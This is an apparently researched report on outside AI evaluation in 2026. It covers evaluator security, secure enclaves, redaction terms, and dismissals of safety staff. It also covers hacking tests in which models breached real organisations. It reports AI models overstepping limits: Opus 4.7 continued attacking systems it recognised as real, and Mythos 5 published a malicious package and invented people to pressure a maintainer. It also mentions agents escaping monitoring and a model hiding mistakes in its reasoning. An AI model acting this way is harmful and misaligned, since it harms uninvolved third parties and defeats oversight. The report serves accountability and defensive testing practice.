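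Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious, so it makes sense to issue separate keys for such models that expire when the test ends.

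In the same year, there were reports of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos and of a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor's business differs from an evaluator's, but a developer that worries about evaluators should worry at least as much about its other suppliers.

Carelessness and stolen passwords seem to be more common problems than evaluators selling secrets to rivals, which happened in none of these cases. The remedies are cheap. Besides the temporary accounts and limited access mentioned earlier, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and a check for forgotten accounts after the work ends. These measures barely reduce the rigour of an evaluation, so developers should start with them.

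### Supervised rooms and company devices

The stricter protections affect the work. OpenAI used escorts and company devices in the review of its monitoring system, and both make it hard to carry documents out of the building. Reuters reported in October 2026 that developers and evaluators were discussing whether to have employees observe embedded teams more generally.

An observer from the company can also answer questions and fetch missing files. But an engineer may be less willing to describe a colleague's mistake while another colleague is listening, and the observer can guess what the evaluators suspect from the files they open. One remedy is to use observers from the security team, who have no stake in the result and don't tell the team under review what they see.

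Evaluators working on company devices may also be unable to install their own software or ask an outside colleague to check a surprising result. They can't safely load held-out questions onto these devices, because the developer controls them. If an evaluation needs both secret questions and secret internals, the evaluator can run the questions separately through an API that stores nothing, or the two sides can use a secure enclave.

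### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer in which a program can run without the computer's owner seeing its data. The processor encrypts everything the program keeps in memory, using a key that never leaves the chip, and decrypts the data inside the chip when it needs to calculate with it. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

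The developer and the evaluator use remote attestation to check which program is running, which they could not learn from encryption alone. They first agree on a program that loads the model, runs it on the questions, marks the answers and releases only the score. When the machine loads the program into the enclave, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would be completely different if someone had altered a single character. The chip signs this hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into it.

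The developer and the evaluator each check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the hash with that of the program they approved. If both match, the developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the evaluator does the same with its questions. The program then runs and outputs the score without either side seeing the other's material.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret one. It showed that the procedure can work, but a frontier model runs on many chips at once, and all the chips and the connections between them need the same protection.

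The enclave is secure because the evaluator sees only the score, but this also causes the biggest loss of rigour, because the evaluator can't read the transcripts. Many of the faults described in earlier sections, such as refusals, broken tools and cheating, were found only because someone read them. The two sides could run transcript scanners inside the enclave, or agree in advance to release a random sample of transcripts after each side has checked it for secrets. Each extra output makes the result more reliable but reveals more of what the enclave is meant to keep secret.

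Attestation confirms which program is running, but not that the developer loaded the right model, so a dishonest developer could supply an older, safer one. To prevent this, the program can publish a hash of the weights, which someone can later check against the weights of the released product. That check requires a trustworthy way to inspect the product. Attackers can also sometimes infer an enclave's secrets from side channels, such as the chip's timing or power use, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

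### Data retention, vetting and cooling-off periods

Developers want evaluators to delete what they collect. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require data to be destroyed, along with rules for storing transcripts securely until then. Deletion limits the damage if someone later breaks into the evaluator's systems, but it also prevents anyone from rechecking the result if, for example, a scoring error comes to light six months later. The developer could keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts and give the evaluator a hash of them, which would reveal any later change.

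The evaluator wants the developer to delete data too, but Hurel and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their queries for signs that someone is trying to copy the model. A developer that does this will read the held-out questions. It could instead record only the number, length and timing of the queries, and ask for the text only if the pattern looks suspicious. This would miss a small, careful theft, but a large one would probably stand out from an evaluator's ordinary workload.

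Vetting means checking the background of the people who will have access. It is reasonable when someone will handle a model without safeguards, but it can take weeks, which is too long for a short evaluation. Vetting also gives the developer a say in who evaluates its model, so the developer could reject a persistent critic and claim security as the reason. Evaluators could reduce that risk by having a government body or an agreed outside firm do the vetting, using criteria written down beforehand.

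According to one of Reuters' sources, the developers have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to keep knowledge from reaching competitors. A stricter version would add a cooling-off period before they could move to a different developer.

The difference matters because the field is so small. Suppose an evaluator has 12 people who can do embedded work, and each assessment needs three of them for three months. The four teams can complete 16 assessments a year if they only have to finish one before starting the next. If they must also wait six months before going to a different developer, each team completes one every nine months, and the total falls to about five a year. Staff could do other work while they wait, but the field would lose most of its capacity for embedded assessments. It would also lose some comparisons, because someone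 who has just examined one company's monitoring may quickly notice what another's lacks.

A ban on simultaneous work seems a fair condition for access to trade secrets. A long cooling-off period should apply, if at all, only to people who have seen something unusually valuable, such as the full recipe for a training run.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

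Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

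Both accounts can be true, since companies often ask for more at first than they later accept. The terms they have agreed to are better evidence than either account.

| Terms | Who approves the text | What the developer may remove | May evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | OpenAI, in writing | Confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models | The excerpts give no such right |
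| Contract seen by Reuters | The developer must consent to any use of confidential information | Confidential information | Not reported |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | METR and Redwood, after feedback from OpenAI | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Yes |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | METR and Redwood, but only for a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
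| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |
| Anthropic, evaluators it knows | The evaluator | Certain kinds of information, in METR's case | Not reported |
| Anthropic, new evaluators | Anthropic | Whatever it declines to approve | Not reported |

### Approval and redaction

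A right to approve the text is the strongest form of control, because the developer can block a report without giving a reason. OpenAI has said that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are legitimate concerns, but a developer can point out a factual mistake without having a veto. The evaluator could then correct it or, if the two still disagree, print the developer's objection beside the finding.

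Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators makes some sense, since a new firm may not know what counts as sensitive. But it also requires a new firm to earn its independence from the company it is judging. The arrangement would be easier to defend if it ended at a fixed point, such as the firm's second report.

In OpenAI's excerpts, "confidential" information includes the outputs of unreleased models, almost anything else the evaluator learns about the company, and even the terms of the contract. A version counts as unreleased if it isn't public when the evaluator wants to publish, so an evaluator who tested an early checkpoint that never became public may still need permission after the final version goes on sale. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete.

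The investigators' private report on the Hugging Face attack quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures about the length of the transcripts.

A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation, especially of what an agent intended, but the brackets at least show readers where they are relying on METR's interpretation. OpenAI's reason is also understandable, because competitors could learn from how its models reason. No definition of "confidential" will remove the underlying problem. Reuters quotes no developer on it, but a person with knowledge of past dealings told the news agency that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to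 judge a model's risk.

### Whether readers learn of a redaction

The next best protection for readers is knowing that something is missing. In August, METR and OpenAI agreed on wording for each redaction where they could. For the rest, the report opened with a statement, like the one in METR's study of four developers, that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR could have changed that statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important and refused to allow any description of it.

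The review of OpenAI's monitoring two months later gave readers less information. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, unlike in some earlier work, and that they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* also reports their explanation that the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the system.

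The 61-page report described ways for agents to escape monitoring, which was a good reason to keep it private. The summary still disclosed that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. But readers couldn't tell from the summary whether OpenAI had removed a worse finding. Security doesn't explain why the evaluators needed permission to write "OpenAI made redactions that matter to our conclusions", since that sentence would reveal no vulnerability.

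Apollo Research negotiated better terms for its work at OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers its right to explain the terms and limits of the work essential to the agreement.

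The rule about unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce. A damaging training record can also be a trade secret, and outsiders can't tell whether a company removed it because it was damaging or because it was secret. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is more useful than that rule because it doesn't depend on proving the company's motive.

Evaluators have wider objections. In September they published a letter calling for three minimum conditions, which are independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a report before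 the company tries to censor it, and no publication clause can prevent that.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Apollo can suggest candidates for OpenAI's list of employees who may speak to Apollo's team, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI officially confirms it in a "formal attestation". If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

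OpenAI has a reasonable case for this. An engineer may be wrong, may know only part of a project or may be speculating. Official confirmation makes a published claim more reliable and protects the engineer from seeing a casual remark in print. However, asking for confirmation also reveals to OpenAI what its staff have been saying. If only two people worked on a training run, a request to confirm a detail may identify the source. Apollo should look for documents first and ask for an attestation only when it finds none.

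Staff had a new reason for caution by the time Apollo's terms became public. Around the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, its contact for the Hugging Face investigators, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who also worked on safety. Understanding AI describes the conflicting explanations for the dismissals.

Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired "because of the way [he] communicated with METR". He said that OpenAI gave him no other reason and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

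By contrast, OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they disputed this in an open letter, the company accused them of a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said it encourages internal discussion of such concerns.

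The three believe their safety work was the real reason. They had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human overseers, while OpenAI's Astra model was making that harder. They also mentioned rumours inside the company that they had tipped off the news site The Information about Astra, which they denied doing.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't published details of the alleged breaches, and it may have privacy or legal reasons not to. The former employees have given specific accounts, but they have an interest in clearing their names. Both explanations could be partly true if the company found real breaches of procedure that it would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

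The uncertainty itself deters staff from speaking freely to evaluators. An engineer who isn't sure that OpenAI retaliated may still decide that a short answer is safer than a full one. Evaluators may then get accurate answers but never hear about problems they didn't know to ask about.

A developer could reduce this fear with written rules. The rules should state which subjects an employee may discuss with a named evaluator, and that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake within those limits. An employee accused of breaking the rules should get the accusation in writing, and someone outside the management chain should review it. The evaluator's contract could also require the developer to report when it removes or disciplines one of the evaluator's contacts during an assessment.

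### One finding under different terms

Suppose an evaluator examines a stage of training in which the developer rewards its model for keeping its reasoning short. The exact reward formula is a trade secret. The evaluator tests the checkpoints from before and after this stage on the same 1,000 tasks. The model leaves its mistakes out of its reasoning in 3 per cent of runs before the stage and 11 per cent after it. An engineer mentions that the team noticed the problem in March. The evaluator concludes that the reward probably taught the model to hide mistakes, and that the company knew.

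Under terms like those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the developer could refuse to approve the report. Once the model was on sale, the evaluator could repeat the test on the public version and might be able to publish the 11 per cent figure. It would still need approval to publish the 3 per cent figure, which came from an unreleased checkpoint. Readers would learn that the model hides mistakes but not that training had made the problem worse.

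Under the contract that Reuters saw, the evaluator would need consent to publish the formula and probably both figures. It might still be able to publish a bare conclusion, such as "one stage of training made the model less open about its mistakes", unless the contract also treated conclusions drawn from confidential information as confidential.

Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, the developer could remove the formula, the figures and the engineer's remark, since none of them is public. The evaluator would then try to agree with the developer on a description, such as "a confidential feature of the reward". If the developer refused any description, the statement at the top of the report could include a warning that something important was missing. The terms of the October review would not guarantee even a warning. The public summary might mention a weakness in training, or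 nothing at all, and readers couldn't tell whether anything had been left out.

Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish its conclusion about the reward. The developer could ask it to remove the formula, and perhaps the figures, but the evaluator could tell readers that they were unable to check the main evidence. To report that the developer knew in March, the evaluator would need a document from that month or a formal attestation. If the developer declined to provide an attestation, the evaluator could say so. Readers would then suspect that the developer knew, but the report would not have established it.

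An evaluator that Anthropic already knew could publish the conclusion, perhaps without the formula, but a new firm would need approval for the whole report.

The evaluator could improve its position under most of these terms by planning for redaction before the work starts. It could get the developer to agree that rates of misconduct are never confidential, even when they come from unreleased checkpoints. It could then publish that the rate rose from 3 to 11 per cent during one stage of training, without describing the reward. A competitor would learn very little from that, but readers would have the main evidence for the finding.

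## Running hazardous tests at an outside vendor

A hacking test that goes wrong can harm people who have never heard of it, unlike a leaked secret, which harms the developer or the evaluator, who both agreed to the work. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' computers while the vendor Irregular was testing them.

### Why testers switch off safeguards

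Developers protect released models against misuse by training them to refuse harmful requests, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, and monitoring for abuse. For hacking tests, they often remove some of these protections so that refusals and filters don't hide what the model can do.

Anthropic's models ran in Irregular's tests without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though they kept their safety training. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the tested models did. Without those safeguards, outsiders were protected mainly by the network's isolation.

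In an isolated test, the agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. It can reach other simulated computers that stand in for the target company's, but the tester blocks every connection to the outside world. Blocking those connections doesn't necessarily protect the tester's own systems, and a sandbox can protect those systems while still letting the agent reach the outside world.

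### Irregular and its tests

Irregular is a Tel Aviv security company formerly called Pattern Labs, according to EDRM (2026). The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) reports that the company is three years old, has raised $80 million, and was valued at $450 million in 2025. Its clients include all four developers.

Irregular describes its usual work in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Before a release, it runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and a baseline model, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Its most advanced tests cover a whole attack instead of a single puzzle. In one, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data in a production database, which holds the live data the business relies on. Irregular invents the company, simulates its network, and gives the model the company's name and the target's internal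 addresses.

### The four disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

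OpenAI reported that a model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target and used credentials to operate the site. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta didn't name the model, but Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered protected systems at three companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

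| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the breach | From April 2026 | Not given | Not given | May 2026 |
| What the model had been told | It was in a simulation with no internet access | It had no internet access; the target was part of a simulation | Not given | To retrieve information from a fictional company |
| What was connected | Test machines had live internet access | Same fault | Same fault | Same fault |
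| Outsiders affected | Three organisations, plus other systems that ran the package | One website | One company | Three companies |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Not given; Irregular told affected developers in late July | Not given; Irregular told affected developers in late July |
| Public disclosure | 30 July, six days after Anthropic identified the incidents | 4 August, six days after Irregular's notice | 5 August, when the press reported it | 18 September, after a press report and about four months after the breach |

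Meta's first statement left out many details. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions. The senator asked for the model's full instructions, a time-stamped account of the incident, and the date Meta told the affected company. She also asked whether anyone had monitored the test as it ran.

Google told the three companies what had happened but did not tell the public for weeks after Irregular's notice. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended, because Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage. This is a poor reason for silence, since Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems, and other users of the same vendor could have learned from the case.

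Irregular maintains that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue in a single scenario. But in Anthropic's account, the three incidents came from three different scenarios. The matching name explains only one of the incidents, while all three involved the open connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, made a similar point in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

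Irregular's account also doesn't give the total number of incidents. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular had already told Google by then. Client confidentiality may explain the refusal, but the public didn't get the answer for another six weeks.

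### How the breaches came to light

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in its own test environment, on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic started searching its old transcripts for anything similar. It found signs of internet access on the first day, stopped all its hacking tests, and identified all three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

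The fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer without OpenAI's accident and Anthropic's search. The earliest breach was in April, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic spotted it for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three breached organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Irregular says such incidents are hard to find because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity, most of it legitimate. It adds that the breaches usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. These are fair reasons why transcripts are hard to monitor. Connection logs are easier to monitor because any successful connection to an outside address is a fault if the test is supposed to be closed, whatever the model was doing.

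### Why nobody caught the open connection

Anthropic attributes the fault to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It told Claude in its instructions that there was no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected, and neither company knew. Neither has published who was supposed to check, but most likely each assumed the other had. Anthropic wrote its instructions as though somebody had confirmed the isolation, and Irregular apparently saw no reason to test a setting it believed was right. Irregular's list of lessons supports this explanation, since it begins with a plan to agree on each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer.

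The false instruction made the open connection more dangerous. A model that has been told it can't reach the internet has a reason to treat any system it finds as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse because in all four runs it identified the company's system as real and continued the attack. In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that by the end of August Anthropic also blamed "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The later judgement is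 better because the misconfiguration explains how Opus 4.7 reached the company but not why it continued the attack.

A separate check also failed. Irregular normally verifies that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company, but this time it missed the match. It attributes the miss to human error and to the real domain being little known.

### The British test with the internet left on

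The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident in July, but it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge, involving seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all on the live internet.

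In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and that the margin was narrow.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures can't be used to compare the two models precisely, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

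UK AISI noticed much faster than Irregular or its clients had. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, its security staff received an alert about data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the test as it ran.

The institute lists several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The agents also had no rules on internet use, although OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as out of scope. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

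No model broke out of its sandbox in either case. Some of the breaches would probably not have happened if Irregular's clients had told their models the truth about the internet connection. But UK AISI had an accident even though its agents had not been falsely told they were offline, which suggests that honesty alone is not enough. Closing the connection would have prevented both accidents, but it would have made the tests somewhat less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

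### What four in 100,000 means

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had breached outside systems, or one in 23,501. Irregular gives a similar rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

Even at a rate this low, breaches become likely when testers run enough simulations. At Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one breach is 19 per cent in 5,000 independent runs and 88 per cent in 50,000. These figures are only a guide because the real runs were not fully independent; four of the six used the same scenario.

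The average also understates the risk in runs that used Irregular's misconfigured machines. Anthropic doesn't say how many such runs there were, but if there were 10,000, the rate among them was 60 per 100,000. In UK AISI's test, where every agent had internet access and the task was very hard, 8 per cent of runs led to unsanctioned actions, many of which failed.

Preventing these intrusions can cost much less than dealing with them. Suppose each affected run causes $200,000 of damage, mostly from investigating the intrusion and replacing credentials. Six would cost $1.2 million. If an engineer spent ten minutes checking the connections before each batch of 100 runs, checking all 141,006 runs would take 235 hours and cost about $35,000 at $150 an hour. A script could do most of that work for less. The damage could also have been much greater, because nothing in the test limited how many strangers'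 computers would install the package, and none of those strangers had agreed to take the risk.

### A procedure for the next test

The developer and the vendor should first agree in writing who is responsible for what. The document should list what the model will be told, every network connection, and which safeguards are off, and name a person at each company who confirms the isolation. Someone comparing "no internet access" in the instructions with an open connection on the list would see the contradiction before the run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* would also require a record of each run's configuration. With that record, a vendor that finds a fault three months later can tell each client whether its runs were affected. Irregular says it plans a clearer process for documenting set-ups, and OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope and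 isolation with outside testers.

Before each run, someone who didn't build the environment should check for ways out by trying to reach outside websites, software registries and name servers from every machine the model could control. If any attempt succeeds, the run shouldn't start. Irregular has gone further by cutting off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

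A connection test won't reveal a flaw that nobody knows about, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices that address this problem. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that testers should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. If a test needs some access, the agent should reach only the addresses on a strict list, through a gateway that the testers monitor.

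Fictional targets need names that no outsider can own. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test, .example and .invalid, which nobody can register. A capable model may infer from such an ending that it is being tested, so a vendor that needs realism can instead register a plausible domain and keep it registered. Safe names are not a substitute for closing the internet connection. Two of Gemini's three breaches followed web searches for the company's name, which led it to credentials that other companies had left publicly accessible.

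Irregular now intends to recheck the domain names it uses before every test run, because people register new domains all the time. Woodward notes that this helps only if someone registered the real domain after Irregular designed the test, which Irregular has not established.

During a test, software should raise an alert whenever a machine contacts an address outside the permitted range. UK AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen. It is also introducing finer controls on internet access and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has added a real-time classifier, and Irregular is expanding its staff's review of what models do.

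A stop rule sets out in advance what happens after an alert. The first unplanned outside connection should end the run and suspend every other run with the same set-up. A named person at each company should be able to order this without the other company's approval, and both companies should preserve the logs. Testing should resume only after someone has checked the isolation again. The model's instructions should also list the systems it may attack and tell it to stop if it reaches anything else. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but given the examples of Opus 4.7 and UK AISI's agents, such instructions are at best a backup.

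Reuters reported that Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* includes best practices for the outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

The contract should also set deadlines for reporting incidents. The vendor and the developer could have 24 hours to inform each other, and 72 hours to inform the affected organisations and any other client that used the same set-up. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to tell Irregular and start contacting the victims, so these limits are realistic. The accounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular published in July and August contain no fixed deadlines.

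The American practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but they are voluntary. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train, test or deploy AI agents, not for those that get hacked.

### Who pays for the damage

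If a company is broken into during someone else's test, it could sue the developer, the vendor or both. To win a negligence claim, it would have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its loss. The developer might blame the vendor's network, and the vendor might blame the developer's instructions or the model's behaviour.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither a developer nor a test vendor could therefore use that defence. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else shares the blame. The argument that the harm was unforeseeable is stronger for a breach in April than for one after July, when every developer knew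 that such a breach could happen.

How courts would apply the law to a test is unsettled. The models were told to attack a target, and they attacked the wrong one while holding a false belief that the testers had given them. A court would have to decide how much fault lies in the instructions, the network and the training. It might first have to decide whether California law applies, since most of the victims are unnamed and Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States.

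The contract between the developer and the vendor can divide the cost of harm between them, but it doesn't bind the victim. It usually divides the cost through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Suppose a vendor indemnifies a developer against mistakes in the test environment, up to its $300,000 fee, and a victim then proves economic losses of $2 million. In California, the victim can generally collect all of that from any defendant who shares the fault, and chooses the developer because it has more money. The developer recovers $300,000 from the vendor and pays the other $1.7 million itself. The developer could negotiate a higher limit, but a small vendor could honour it only with adequate insurance.

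The disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't mention compensation or indemnities. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement isn't an admission of legal liability.

Criminal law is even less certain. American computer-crime law generally applies only when someone intentionally gains access without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at Irregular or its clients meant to attack a real company. A tester that knew about the open connection and kept running the same test would be in a much weaker position. Data-protection law could also apply if the rows that Opus 4.7 reached contained personal information. The Record reported that, as of August, it was unclear whether any police force or regulator had opened an investigation, or whether any victim was considering legal action.

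## Checking the vendor's results and the audit itself

Even a test that harms nobody can give a wrong answer, so anyone relying on an outside result should ask whether the measurement is sound, whether the tested model is the one people use, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, an evaluator might measure a model's hacking skill accurately, but the developer might then release a different version.

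### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

In Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, a model changes a real software project, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February to replace that older benchmark, whose tasks had increasingly leaked into training data. On the 731 public tasks, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then examined the tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

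An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one in the project's own software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation in July.

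In many broken tasks, the hidden tests check for something the instructions never mention, so a correct solution fails. In others, the tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task involving a rule that should return "true" when a value is not in a list. The project's original code had a bug, and the benchmark copied the tests that went with it, so a model's code had to return the wrong answer to pass. The post appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, months before OpenAI changed its mind.

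If 30 per cent of the 731 tasks are broken, 512 are sound. A score of 80.3 per cent means that the model solved about 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those must have been broken. The model may have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had memorised the original code. The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's lower and higher counts.

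| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest successes on broken tasks | Possible score on sound tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 531 | 56 | 73–100% |
| 219 (OpenAI's estimate of 30%) | 512 | 75 | 72–100% |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 105 | 70–100% |

At first nobody had checked OpenAI's audit as a whole. The audit's agents and engineers looked closely only at the 286 flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed in the other 445.

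In October 2026, researchers from Scale AI and another AI company, Reflection AI, published a review of all 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66 per cent of the total. This is far higher than OpenAI's estimate, largely because 247 of those 480 tasks had faults in the grading software or the test environment. For example, some scripts ran a project's whole collection of tests and crashed. The faults OpenAI had looked for, which were missing requirements, contradictory instructions and weak tests, account for 190 tasks, or 26 per cent of all 731. The two audits therefore roughly agree on how many tasks have these faults, though they may not agree on which ones.

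The two counts agree less on weak tests. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks with weak tests, whereas OpenAI's engineers chose that fault most often for about 69 tasks, or 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The difference matters because weak tests inflate scores, while most of the other faults lower them.

To check a repaired instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The review took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. At $100 an hour, the review would cost about $40,000, which is not much for a benchmark that companies cite when they release a model.

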